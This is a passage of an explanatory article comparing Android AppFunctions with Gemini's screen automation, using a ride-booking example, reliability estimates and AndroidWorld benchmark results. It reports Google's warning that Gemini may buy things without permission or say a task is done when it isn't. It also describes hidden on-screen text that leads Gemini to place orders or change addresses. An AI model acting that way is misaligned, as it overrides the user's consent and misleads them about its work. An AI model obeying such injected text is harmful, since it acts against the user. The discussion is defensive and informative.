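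### Ordering a ride with declared functions

Android Authority lists an Uber ride among the things Gemini could arrange this way. The functions below are an invented example for a ride company, written in the format of Google's documentation. `TODO()` stands in for the app's own code.

```kotlin
/**
 * Get prices and waiting times. Does not book a ride.
 *
 * @param destination Where the passenger wants to go.
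 * @return The available rides, each with an ID and a price.
 */
@AppFunctionDeclaration(isDescribedByKDoc = true)
suspend fun getRideOptions(
    destination: String,
): List<RideOption> = TODO()

/**
 * Book one of the rides from getRideOptions.
 *
 * @param optionId The ID of the ride the passenger chose.
 * @return The booking, with the driver's arrival time.
 */
@AppFunctionDeclaration(isDescribedByKDoc = true)
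suspend fun bookRide(
    optionId: String,
): Booking = TODO()
```

When the developer builds the app, Google's software turns the function declarations and the descriptions in their comments into a file, which Android uses to index the functions. Gemini reads the descriptions to decide which function to call.

If the user says "get me a ride to the airport", Gemini would call `getRideOptions` with the airport as the destination. The app would return a list of rides with prices. Gemini would show them to the user and, once the user picks one, call `bookRide` with that ride's ID, all without having to find a button in the app.

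Gemini could still get the request wrong, for instance by choosing the wrong airport in a city with two. If it passed a destination the app couldn't use, the app could return one of Google's standard errors, such as those for an invalid input or an item that doesn't exist. The error would identify what had failed, and Gemini could then ask the user for the missing detail.

### Ordering the same ride through the screen

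According to Google's *Ask Gemini to handle your multi-step tasks in select Android apps*, Gemini first checks whether a connected app can do the job. If none can, it may ask for more details and show the user a plan to approve.

Google's *Android Computer Control* describes the next steps. The first time Gemini uses a ride app, Android asks the user for permission. Android then runs the app on a virtual display, a second screen that exists only in software, so the user can keep using the phone. Gemini captures what is on that display and chooses an action, and Android carries out the tap, swipe or typing. This repeats with the updated display until the task is finished. Gemini can use up to six apps in one session, one after another.

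9to5Google's *Gemini screen automation for Android apps has free, AI Pro usage limits* reports that Google's servers determine where to scroll, tap and type, so the phone presumably sends them the contents of the screen. At launch, people with free accounts could make five screen automation requests a day, and subscribers to the most expensive plan could make 120.

To find a ride to the airport, Gemini would tap the destination box, type "airport", pick a search result, wait for the prices and scroll through the cars. In *Gemini ran my errands on the Pixel 10*, Singh (2026) asked Gemini for a few Uber options to the airport and whether the prices were unusually high. Gemini went through the same steps in the app that Singh would have taken by hand. It reported the cost of each type of car and confirmed that none included surge pricing, the higher fares Uber charges when demand is high. Gemini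 leaves the user to review the checkout page and make the final payment.

The declared version needs two function calls, while the on-screen version might need a dozen taps and text entries. If each step works 95% of the time, as in the calculation for Siri AI's long chains, two calls would succeed about 90% of the time and 12 screen actions about 54%. This slightly underestimates screen automation, because Gemini checks the screen after each tap and can go back if it has opened the wrong page. In Siddiqui's test with Zomato, it got past an unexpected screen about dark mode before searching for the restaurant.

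### Work for developers, and changes to the app

The ride company has to write each function, describe it clearly and test whether assistants choose it correctly. It can also offer its service through its own server using MCP, the standard that Voorhees compared to Apple's tools. That server can work with other platforms too, but the company has to keep it running. Screen automation needs no changes to the app. Google's *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* says developers are "fully in control" of the functions they offer, while the assistant is in control when it uses the screen.

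Redesigning the app should not affect its declared functions. The company could move the booking button or replace every menu, and `bookRide` would still work as long as the code behind it did. The functions can break when the service itself changes, for instance if the company starts requiring a pickup point that the old function didn't take as input.

Screen automation has the opposite weakness. Gemini reads the app's screen anew each time, so it can probably cope with a button that has moved or changed color. A new step, an ambiguous icon or a pop-up offer is more likely to cause a mistake, and the company behind the app may not find out because it didn't build or test the connection.

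### What Gemini sees, and how it goes wrong

A declared function gives the assistant only what the developer chose to return, such as three prices and three waiting times. When Gemini works from the screen, it may also see the user's home address, past trips and messages from a driver. Google limits this access by running the app in its own window, so Gemini can't reach the rest of the phone. It also advises people not to use screen automation for emergencies or tasks involving sensitive information.

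Google warns on its help page that Gemini may tap the wrong button, put the wrong quantity in a cart, buy something without permission or report that a task is done when it isn't. None of the Siri AI testers described that last error. Google doesn't give a rate for any of these errors, so the list isn't evidence that Gemini makes more mistakes than Siri AI.

Hostile instructions are a danger with both methods, since a function can return a stranger's message or review. But a screen contains more text that nobody chose for the assistant to read, and more buttons to press. In Google's examples, hidden text makes Gemini place an order, change a delivery address or send a message through an app. An assistant with only `getRideOptions` and `bookRide` could still book an unwanted ride, but it couldn't change the user's saved address, because it would have no function for that.

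The user has more chances to step in when Gemini works on the screen than with declared functions. They can watch it live, and stop it or take over at any point. Gemini is also supposed to pause for passwords and payment details, and to ask before it messages a driver or changes an address. A declared function gives the user much less to watch. A call to `bookRide` may finish in a second, so a confirmation has to come before the call.

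These protections work best if the user pays attention, which partly defeats the purpose of handing over an errand. Google calls monitoring the most important protection and holds users responsible for what Gemini does, including purchases they didn't expect. Singh did watch Gemini work, but out of fascination, which will presumably wear off.

### Reach, and the interests of app makers

Screen automation avoids the wait for developers, which has held Siri AI back more than any other problem. Google added more than 100 apps in eight months without their makers having to write any code. Singh found the automated apps less frustrating than third-party apps with a direct connection, though ordering groceries and coffee took some back-and-forth. This is one person's experience with a handful of errands, but it suggests that a direct connection doesn't always work better for the user.

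An assistant that can read screens could in principle try any app, but Google has given up much of that reach by allowing Gemini to use only 114. That total isn't comparable with the 300,000 apps Apple claimed in September, but Gemini's list is clearly too short to replace broad support from developers. Google probably keeps it short so it can test each app and limit harm, although that is a guess.

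Other assistants can't simply copy the method, because Android allows screen automation only by an assistant that the phone's maker has preinstalled. Similarly, only authorized system assistants can call other apps' AppFunctions. The Commission wants Google to share this advantage.

Screen automation gives app makers more reason to worry about losing contact with their customers, because they don't decide which buttons Gemini may press. In Siddiqui's test, Gemini rather than the user dealt with Zomato's promotion, adding a free dessert to the order. Some companies may still welcome the orders, especially if they can't afford to build a connection to the assistant.

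Companies can regain some control by building a connected app. Under Google's rules as of June, screen automation doesn't work on apps that are available as connected apps. This gives app makers a reason to declare their own actions, but those who don't want Gemini to use their apps at all would need another way to block it.

### Benchmark results

AndroidWorld, which Rawles and colleagues introduced in 2024, is a widely used benchmark for agents that operate phone apps. It has 116 tasks, such as adding an event to a calendar, across 20 apps. It checks the phone's state after each task instead of relying on the agent's report. The best agent in the original paper completed 30.6 percent of the tasks.

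Scores rose quickly in 2025. Google reported about 70 percent for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, a model built to operate screens, and the Chinese company ByteDance reported 73.3 percent for its UI-TARS-2. The scores differ by about four tasks, too few to show which model was better. Both results are more than a year old, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

Even a perfect score on AndroidWorld wouldn't mean Gemini could order a ride every time. The benchmark's apps don't require a sign-in, and many are simple open-source programs. A commercial ride app has changing prices, advertisements and a real driver who sets off when someone books. The benchmark's agents also work alone from start to finish, while Gemini can ask a question, hand over to the user or leave the payment to them. That makes some errors less harmful, but it also means "success" is different in the two settings.

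Because these agents work through the screen, their scores also say nothing about how often Siri AI would choose the right declared action.

### Screen operation and Siri AI

Siri AI can't tap buttons in another company's app in either the June version or the November developer preview. Onscreen awareness doesn't give it this ability, though the two are easy to confuse. If a ride app is open and the user says "book this one", Siri AI may be able to tell which car they mean, but it still needs an action from the app to book it.

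The closest feature Apple has announced is the Passwords app's ability to replace a weak password on a website, which isn't part of Siri AI.
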